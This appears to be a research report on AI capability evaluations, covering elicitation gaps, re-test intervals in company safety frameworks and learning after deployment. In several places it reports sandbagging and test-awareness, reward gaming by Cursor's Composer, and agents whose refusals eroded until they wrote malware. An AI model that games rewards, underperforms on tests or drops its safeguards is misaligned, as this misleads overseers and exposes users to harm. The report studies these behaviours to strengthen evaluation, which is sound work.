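Several groups have measured that gap, and it can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested a fairly small open-weight model on hacking exercises written for high-school students. They tried five ways to improve it, including retries, prompts that the model rewrote itself and training on its own successful solutions. With only eight GPU-hours and no outside help, they raised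 its score by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

For more recent models, a larger token budget can be enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of an attempt under the 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the maximum below $60, so the $1,000 in the example would pay for about a hundred average attempts. AISI also warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The same 25-point rise would take the imagined model from 18% to 43%, above the apprentices.

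The gap varies widely between subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, up to | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
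| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than six-hundredfold. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which overstates the benefit to users who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the testers told the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they didn't.

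McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on AISI's own hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Even when a model's score stops rising, that is evidence of inability only if the score is low. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, but the oldest could get no further, while the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the attack.

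A model that runs out of tokens on a task may still fail with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, yet raising the limit brought a negligible improvement. The experiments used limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, so a twentyfold increase might have helped more. AISI finds that newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones, so evaluators can't correct for a token limit by adding a fixed amount to every score.

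Models may also recognise tests and deliberately underperform. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2026 Anthropic report includes outside testers' conclusion that Claude 4.6 showed too much awareness of being tested for their results to be reliable evidence of alignment.

### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published two papers in 2024 on the assumptions behind this kind of argument. One of them, *Declare and Justify*, proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, defend them, and submit the defence to outside experts. It lists three assumptions for an existing model: that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that the elicitation was adequate. The template includes all three as side claims.

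Goemans and colleagues consider a proxy task valid if performance on it correlates with the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart require that any model that fails the proxy task also be unable to do the dangerous one. Their condition is the right one for ruling out a capability. Even if scores on capture-the-flag exercises correlate with hacking ability, a model could do badly on them and still get into a power station's network by a method the exercises don't test.

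Predicting what the next model will be able to do requires seven assumptions. Evaluators have to foresee the new routes to harm. "Precursor" abilities must always appear before the dangerous ones, and evaluators need valid tests for these precursors and adequate elicitation. The gap in training compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability has to be wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Evaluators also have to track everything that makes models more capable and turn this into accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could feasibly track these inputs, but that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about precursors and the gap. They want regulators to halt development when the stakes are high and an assumption does not hold with very high probability.

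*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* goes further and argues that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on ability or reliably forecast future abilities, and that more thorough testing of the same kind will not change this. One reason it gives is that a model partly competent at each component of a dangerous task might learn the rest from context while working on it, which a test of the components would miss.

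Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where the ceiling only has to cover what human attackers can get out of the model. Evaluators could in principle establish that ceiling by being consistently better at elicitation than the attackers, though Barnett and Thiergart doubted that anyone was doing this in 2024. They don't think this approach would work for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester knows how to bring out.

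Their view of forecasting has held up well since then. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. An eightfold increase takes 24 months at the first rate and 14 at the second. Anyone who had extrapolated the trend would have correctly predicted that models would improve but been badly wrong about when, and scheduling the next test depends on that timing. The estimate also depends on the token budget used in testing. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The task lengths are also uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of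 the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

The larger gains from bigger budgets support doubts that testing can establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. The 2026 Singapore Consensus likewise states that established methods cannot provide high-confidence assurances about worst-case risk. Nobody has found a way to prove a strict ceiling from a model's behaviour, but whether a release decision needs one is a separate question.

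### When heavy elicitation gives a usable ceiling

The best reply builds on the exception for misuse. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats the testers as stand-ins for the attackers. If the testers have more skill and labour than the attackers, and access to the same published techniques, it is reasonable to infer that the attackers could not achieve what the testers failed to achieve.

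Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss for anyone to download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and computing worth millions of dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on biology, with web browsing, and on 264 hacking challenges. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the internal biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means meaningful help for novices in creating known threats.

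The hacking scores hardly changed. Even after the extra training, the model completed none of the simulated networks without hints. Two other methods, training on successful solutions and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. This helps explain why more hacking training did so little. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

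This is much better evidence than an ordinary failed test, and for a model this far from the threshold it seems good enough to act on. It is still a ceiling on what one very capable team could do with the methods of 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, and GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from a better scaffold. The comparison with o3 is only as good as the tests that placed o3 below High. Redwood Research also doubts that any developer can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which is what a permanent public release calls for. (How long such a result lasts is a matter for re-testing.)

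Further training can also reach abilities that prompting misses. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models built to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to recover those abilities without the password. But someone has to supply the examples, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can do so for attacks that humans haven't discovered. Redwood Research adds that a model may do worse by imitating people than by using its own methods. So the approach is less convincing for the models that cause the most concern than for models weaker than the experts who test them.

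### What interpretability would have to deliver

Another way to get a ceiling would be to examine the network's internal computations, as interpretability research aims to do. Finding the mechanism for a dangerous skill would show that the model has the skill, but a behavioural test that the model passes already shows that. To replace behavioural tests in an inability argument, interpretability would have to show that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the model. It would also have to account for skills that the model could assemble from partial ones or learn from text in its context, because these need not exist as separate components.

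Researchers would then need to know how often the method misses a skill the model has. They could measure this on models known to have the skill, as long as the testers did not know which models those were. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study with ten specially prepared models, researchers tried several promising internal methods only after learning which models were hiding skills, and the sample was too small to estimate detection rates. Even if a method had caught the hidden skill in ten models out of ten, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

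## How long a result lasts: re-test intervals and safety margins in company frameworks

Even a convincing upper limit on a model's abilities, such as the one OpenAI established for gpt-oss, holds only for a limited time. Leading developers therefore publish documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, that include rules for when they will test again. Depending on the rule, they re-test after a set amount of time, when the computing behind a model grows, or when they release a new version. Since 2023, the three companies with the best-known frameworks have made these rules less specific.

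### What the companies promise

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, promising to re-test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as extra computing. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training compute. Anthropic also promised a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the danger level with six times the effective compute.

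The company struggled to keep these promises. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that a review in October 2024 found that the latest tests had finished three days late, some had left out basic elicitation techniques, and those in one subject were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer. It doubled the calendar interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the three-month schedule had led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

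Under the revised rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a full re-test was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no way to measure them. Staff also had to forecast informally how much test results would improve before the next round. They left "headroom" in case customers fine-tuned the model or thieves modified it, though the company said these effects were very difficult to estimate.

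The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and contains neither the fourfold trigger nor a numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and its riskiest internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of the company determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. These are deadlines for publishing an analysis. Each Risk Report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so its information could be seven months old by the time the next report appears.

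OpenAI started with a stricter trigger for re-testing. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. The company would also act on forecasts. In one scenario, staff discover a much better prompting technique and calculate that a model still in training will reach the highest risk level within six months. The company then stops training until it has adequate safeguards.

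OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with a list of events that trigger testing. The company tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the state of the art, and any existing model whose conditions of use change enough to undermine the earlier findings. Smaller updates also require testing if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It is hard to know whether an update has done so without testing it, although OpenAI can run quick automated tests on many versions and save slower expert studies for doubtful cases. OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and promises to reassess as techniques improve, but it sets no safety margin. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the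 framework again.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions promise to test the most powerful models "regularly". They keep the first version's useful idea of setting the alert score low enough that a model should trigger it before reaching the danger level, even if the model reaches that level between tests.

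| Framework | When to assess again | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months | 6 times the effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | 4 times the effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated improvements | Headroom and informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus significantly more capable models | No figure |
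| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times the effective compute, or a major breakthrough | Acts on forecasts |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New models and significant changes | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Early alert score |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Regularly", plus exceptional increases | Early alert score |

Many other companies promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve companies with published frameworks had written anything about how often to test; Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had not. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median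 of 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54% on risk treatment and 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored what companies had written down, so good unwritten practices would not have raised a company's score.

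The law may make vague promises more attractive, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework. A company that promises a test every three months and finishes three days late has arguably violated its framework, while one that promises to test "regularly" has not.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a common minimum. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools or more computing per answer could each do this. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment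 before putting the change on the market.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model and its uses have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Exempting unchanged models is reasonable when the concern is new weights or tools, but the report would not cover a better attack technique unless the company noticed it and updated the report for that reason.

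The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for possible capability improvements after the assessment, abilities the testers may have missed, and any past errors in similar assessments. These are the right considerations, but the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### How large a margin would have to be

An interval between tests is safe only if the margin exceeds the largest gain that could occur within it. A rough calculation shows how quickly this requirement grows. Suppose evaluators measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, and that this length doubles every $d$ months as developers release updates. Let $T$ be the number of months between tests, and let $G$ be the factor by which better elicitation could later raise the measured result. The required margin is then

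$$M = G \times 2^{T/d}.$$

If $G$ is 2 and the tests are six months apart, a four-month doubling time requires a margin of $2 \times 2^{1.5}$, or about 5.7. A two-month doubling time requires a margin of $2 \times 2^3$, or 16. If the danger level were set at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the developer would have to act when a model could complete tasks of about 7 hours in the first case and 2.5 hours in the second. The table gives the required margin for other intervals, with $G$ still at 2.

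| Months between tests | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 16 | 128 |

Testing more often helps a lot when progress is fast, but it cannot reduce the margin below $G$. If a model's score is within a factor of $G$ of the danger level, no re-test interval is safe. Anthropic's models seem to be approaching this point on one threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

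The formula also helps to judge Anthropic's decision to test less often but more thoroughly. Suppose that rushed tests every three months leave a possible elicitation gain of 4, and careful tests every six months leave a gain of 2. If abilities double every four months, the rushed schedule needs a margin of 6.7 and the careful one 5.7, so the change was an improvement. If they double every two months, the figures are 11.3 and 16, and the rushed schedule is better. (Doing careful tests every three months would be better than either, at a margin of 5.7 even with two-month doubling, but would need more staff.)

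Rules based on effective compute have an advantage over calendar rules when progress speeds up. If a developer re-tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, faster progress brings the next test forward, and the margin has to cover a factor of 4 however long that increase takes. A calendar rule gets weaker as progress speeds up unless someone shortens the interval. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer covered the fourfold interval and left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Its 2025 policy also let the company set a shorter interval for a model just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase, which is sensible when the margin is thin.

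### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes steady growth at a known rate, but the rule it illustrates is about the largest possible gain. Developers improve their models in steps, and six months of progress may reach users in one release the week after a test. If the doubling time could be anywhere from two to four months, a margin based on three months will be too small about as often as it is too large. A company that wants to be 95% sure its margin is large enough has to assume faster growth than that.

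The interval should also include the time needed to act on the next result. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for testing and a decision. Adding that month to the six months raises the required margin from 5.7 to 6.7 with a four-month doubling time, and from 16 to 22.6 with a two-month doubling time. Building new safeguards could take longer. For a model with published weights, the developer can't act on later results, so the margin has to cover every improvement anyone will ever make to it.

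The formula needs a separate allowance for test error, because a measured task length can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Other omissions make the formula too strict. A model whose weights and tools stay the same doesn't follow the industry's doubling trend, so only $G$ applies to it. The trend may also already include some of the elicitation gain, since better scaffolds and larger token budgets helped produce the trend. Multiplying the trend by the elicitation gain would then count that part of the gain twice.

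A more serious problem is that many dangerous abilities have no scale on which doubling means anything. Evaluators can measure whether a model completes hacking tasks twice as long as before, but nobody can say what it would mean for a model to be half as helpful to a novice making a pathogen. Evaluators therefore can't convert a factor of 5.7 into a pass mark on a biology test.

### Improvements without retraining

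Evidence about $G$ goes back to at least 2023, when Tom Davidson and colleagues published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training compute would have been needed to match the benchmark improvements from better prompting, tools, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. Most of these techniques had a "compute-equivalent gain" of more than fivefold, and some of more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

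On those figures, a single overlooked technique could use up far more than the factor of 1.5 left in Anthropic's original buffer. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the gains applied to particular benchmarks and competent testers were already using many of the techniques. Developers have since built several of them into their products. The margin has to cover the gain from techniques the testers did not use, which is unknown almost by definition.

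AISI's more recent results still give an idea of its size. With the larger token budget, a frontier model could reliably complete cyber tasks about seven times as long as with the smaller one. An evaluator who had used the smaller budget would therefore have needed a margin of about 20-fold for a six-month interval with four-month doubling. Much of that margin is avoidable, since the evaluator can use the larger budget from the start. Memory and learning from users can add other kinds of gains after release.

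### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If abilities can appear suddenly, a smooth formula could be badly wrong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by researchers mostly at Google, described many tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called an ability emergent only if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

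Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tasks. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will show no improvement for a long time and then a sharp rise, even if the model is improving steadily. When they gave partial credit for the same outputs, most of the jumps they examined turned into smooth curves.

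Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in AISI's The Last Ones, and the model has to get every step right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability $s$, it completes the whole attack with probability $s^{32}$.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% is a modest improvement, but it makes the whole attack about 15 times as likely to succeed. The rise is less steep if attackers can retry failed steps, as real attackers often can. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. It doesn't matter to the victim that the underlying improvement was smooth, because a partly completed attack does no damage. But an evaluator who measures individual steps has a chance of predicting the jump, while recording only completed attacks gives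 almost no chance of doing so.

This supports Google DeepMind's approach of setting an early alert score, provided that the score measures the parts of a task as well as the whole. Even such a score doesn't guarantee a warning, because someone has to choose the partial measure before the ability appears, and researchers have often found the right one only afterwards.

### Can anyone forecast the rate?

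Trends in task length are the most useful basis for a forecast so far. METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, with a larger set of tasks, it estimated a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. For a six-month interval and $G = 2$, that change raises the required margin from 3.6 to more than 5. AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks shortened by a similar proportion, so a developer using the older rates would have set its margin too low.

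The way developers improve their models can also change. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training. A trend fitted to earlier releases would not have included this change.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called its forecasts of later test results informal estimates and aimed to improve them until people could rely on them for risk judgements. Until then, it is safer to assume that progress will continue at its fastest recent rate unless there is evidence that it will be slower. Regulators could also ask developers, who see new models first, for their internal forecasts, but developers have a commercial reason to say that progress will be slow.

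### Treating evidence as something that expires

Instead of setting one interval for every model, a developer could track how much confidence the evidence still supports. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, make a proposal of this kind for organisations that use AI. They write $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E)$ for the confidence that the evidence $E$ justifies a decision $D$, such as keeping a model in service. The organisation sets a threshold $\tau(D)$ in advance, higher for decisions that could do more harm, and acts only while

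$$\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D).$$

Among other properties, they require evidence to have "temporal validity", meaning it must stay current. Confidence decays as evidence ages, and re-certification is due before confidence falls to the threshold. If new evidence doesn't restore confidence, the organisation can defer the decision, add other controls, or accept that it can't yet justify the decision.

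To turn this into a date, the organisation needs to estimate how fast its confidence decays. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that its model is below a capability threshold, requires 95% confidence, and thinks there is a 1% chance each month that some change has made the finding out of date. Its confidence falls to 95% after about four months, or after about two if the monthly chance is 2%. If its confidence started at 96%, it would fall to 95% in about one month even at the 1% rate. More thorough testing therefore justifies a longer interval, which a fixed six-month rule doesn't allow for.

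Srivastava and Sah describe their confidence score as a "conceptual construct" and leave the method of measuring it to future work. Steady decay is also a poor description of how evidence about an AI model loses value, because the loss is slow while the weights are unchanged and attackers learn new techniques, but an update can make most of the evidence irrelevant in a day. A workable rule would require a new test on the due date or before any significant update, whichever comes first.

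Developers could use their own records to estimate how quickly test results go out of date. They would need to publish what they expected each model to score at the next test, what it scored, and how often a finding that a model was below a threshold had stopped being true by then. Anthropic's 2025 policy already required informal forecasts of this kind. If developers publicly scored a few years of these forecasts, regulators could use the results to choose a re-test interval, which would be better than picking a round number of months.

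## Certifying a system that keeps learning: a coding assistant and the medical device rules

A rule that requires a new test before every significant update works only if somebody decides when to update. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates without anyone deciding when. Evaluators test CodeBot before its release. After its release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later everyone is using a model that no evaluator has tested.

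### How the certificate goes out of date

Before release, the evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has only a limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. These findings can stop being true even if nobody attacks the system.

One way is capability drift. Security researchers use CodeBot for legitimate work and discuss vulnerabilities with it. The model learns from these conversations and gets better at exploiting the vulnerabilities, although nobody set out to teach it that.

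Learning can also weaken CodeBot's refusals. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they need the code for a penetration test, a simulated attack that a company commissions on its own systems. Many of them are telling the truth, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will learn to comply more often. More feedback won't correct this, because a criminal who gets working malware is just as satisfied as a security professional.

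Capability drift defeats a safety case based on CodeBot's inability to cause harm, even if CodeBot still refuses every bad request, and eroding refusals are enough to defeat one that relies on safeguards. Repeating the original tests might not reveal either change, because CodeBot could also learn to recognise the style of test questions and answer them more cautiously.

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, already runs a supervised version of this loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrains its Composer model on billions of tokens from user interactions. Software converts users' reactions into a reward score, and training adjusts all the weights to raise that score. Staff then test the new version and release it if they find no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a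 trial with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool requests, so Composer began sending invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such habits sooner than a simulation would. That is plausible for habits that annoy users, but users would welcome CodeBot refusing fewer requests.

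### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, divide continual learning into three levels, according to what the system's experience changes.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model is working with | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
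| Stored memory | Notes, files or saved skills that the model can look up | Across sessions | Delete the entry |
| Parameters | The weights, or how the system's parts connect | Across sessions | Restore an earlier version |

They describe all three with one formula. Let $z$ be the system's internal state, which includes its context, memory and weights. Its answer to an input $x$ is a random draw from

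$$p(\cdot \mid z, x).$$

In a frozen system the state $z$ never changes, so a test of how the system responds to an input $x$ also holds next month and for every other user. In a learning system each exchange changes $z$, so two users who later ask the same question may get answers from different distributions. The evaluators measured $p(\cdot \mid z_0, x)$, where $z_0$ is the state at release.

Learning from context and stored memory is already standard. Chatbots remember earlier conversations, and coding agents save notes and reusable skills. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat changing the weights after release as a research topic and exclude ordinary new versions from their definition. Cursor's system is a borderline case, since it learns from users all day but each round ends in a version that staff can test. Tools for updating weights after release are also spreading. *Reef* (2026), an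 open-source system released in September, updates a model's weights from live use without interrupting the service. The most capable general-purpose models still reach the public as numbered versions. Barez thought in January that learning at scale was still fairly far off for these models, but coding assistants were doing it two months later.

Barez does not count memory as continual learning, because a developer can delete a harmful document from memory but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is a good reason to prefer memory when something needs repair. But the original test results can still stop applying, because memory can greatly change a system's behaviour without changing its weights.

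### What experiments have measured

The clearest evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave a coding agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software repairs and let it write notes on strategies it had learned. Then they asked it for malicious code, first without the notes and then with them. In a second experiment, software spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a different agent used, keeping changes that improved the agent's results on harmless programming problems. The table shows the share of malicious requests that each agent refused and the share for which it produced harmful code. The "simple fix" was an added instruction, which in the first experiment told the agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself.

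| | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Rearranged steps: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Nobody changed the weights or showed either agent anything harmful. The second agent had come to write three solutions and choose among them. It tended to choose the most detailed one, which for malware requests was one that worked. The cause in the memory experiment is less clear. The agent's own lessons may have weakened its refusals, or any long stretch of coding text before the request might have done the same, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two. The difference matters little for a safety case, since the notes would be in place for real users either way.

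Changing the weights had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let two small models write coding problems for themselves and train on the solutions for 200 steps. Every ten steps they measured the share of harmful requests that the models responded to safely, and it declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. In a February 2026 talk, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan cites other work in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training.

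Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from this it had learned that refunds earn high ratings. An evaluator could have extrapolated the gradual decline of the self-trained models, but a test of the service agent at round 50 would have given no warning. (With one simulation and ten queries per check, this shows that sudden changes can happen and says little about how often.)

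All these experiments measured safeguards. An agent that refuses less often reveals more of the ability it already had. There is much less evidence about models gaining dangerous abilities by learning during use, but some models now improve substantially with practice on harmless tasks. When the research group Epoch AI had models play a board game ten times, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to do so, according to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. If this carries over to hacking, an evaluator who wipes a model's memory after every attempt will miss whatever the model could have learned by the tenth.

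A system can also gain skill from a stronger model. In *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025), GPT-5 monitors the smaller GPT-5-mini as it answers 98 questions about a simulated cyberattack, and gives it advice that the system stores and retrieves for later questions. Evaluators who tested only GPT-5-mini would not be testing the system in use.

Learning in use also threatens inability arguments that rely on filtered training data. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a strong learner could learn the removed material after release, and that an attacker could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time.

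### Testing where a system could go

Ideally, evaluators would test a learning system after every change. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates once a minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating the system's trajectory, meaning how its abilities and tendencies change as it gains experience.

Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of simulated sessions in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the outside world. They would script some of the series in advance, including attempts to corrupt the system. In others, simulated users would react to what the system did, or the system would choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning to run ordinary tests of ability and safety. With CodeBot, they could simulate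 six months of work for security researchers and measure its hacking score after each month. The results would show how ordinary use tends to change the system and how hard an attacker would have to work to make it dangerous.

After release, a monitor would use a copy's current state and likely next inputs to forecast, for example, the probability that its hacking score would pass a threshold. Evaluators could train the monitor on the sandbox records, since each one contains a state, the interactions that followed and the measured result. The monitor should also report the uncertainty of its forecasts and raise an alarm when a copy becomes hard to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within a session.

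A good monitor would supply the forecast needed to set re-test intervals for each copy. So far researchers have built only parts of the sandbox. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a sequence of related problems and rewards it for using what it learned from the earlier ones. *MemEvoBench* (2026) mixes misleading entries into an agent's memory and tests for 36 types of risk in seven fields. Simulating months of use is harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says evaluators might be able to create an artificial memory as large as a real one, but probably couldn't reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work.

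### Small differences and multiple end states

Even a realistic sandbox could mislead evaluators, for two reasons that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

First, small differences might grow. Suppose two copies of CodeBot start almost identical, and the gap between them doubles every $h$ interactions. If the initial gap is $\delta$ and a forecast becomes useless once the gap reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

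$$t^* = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

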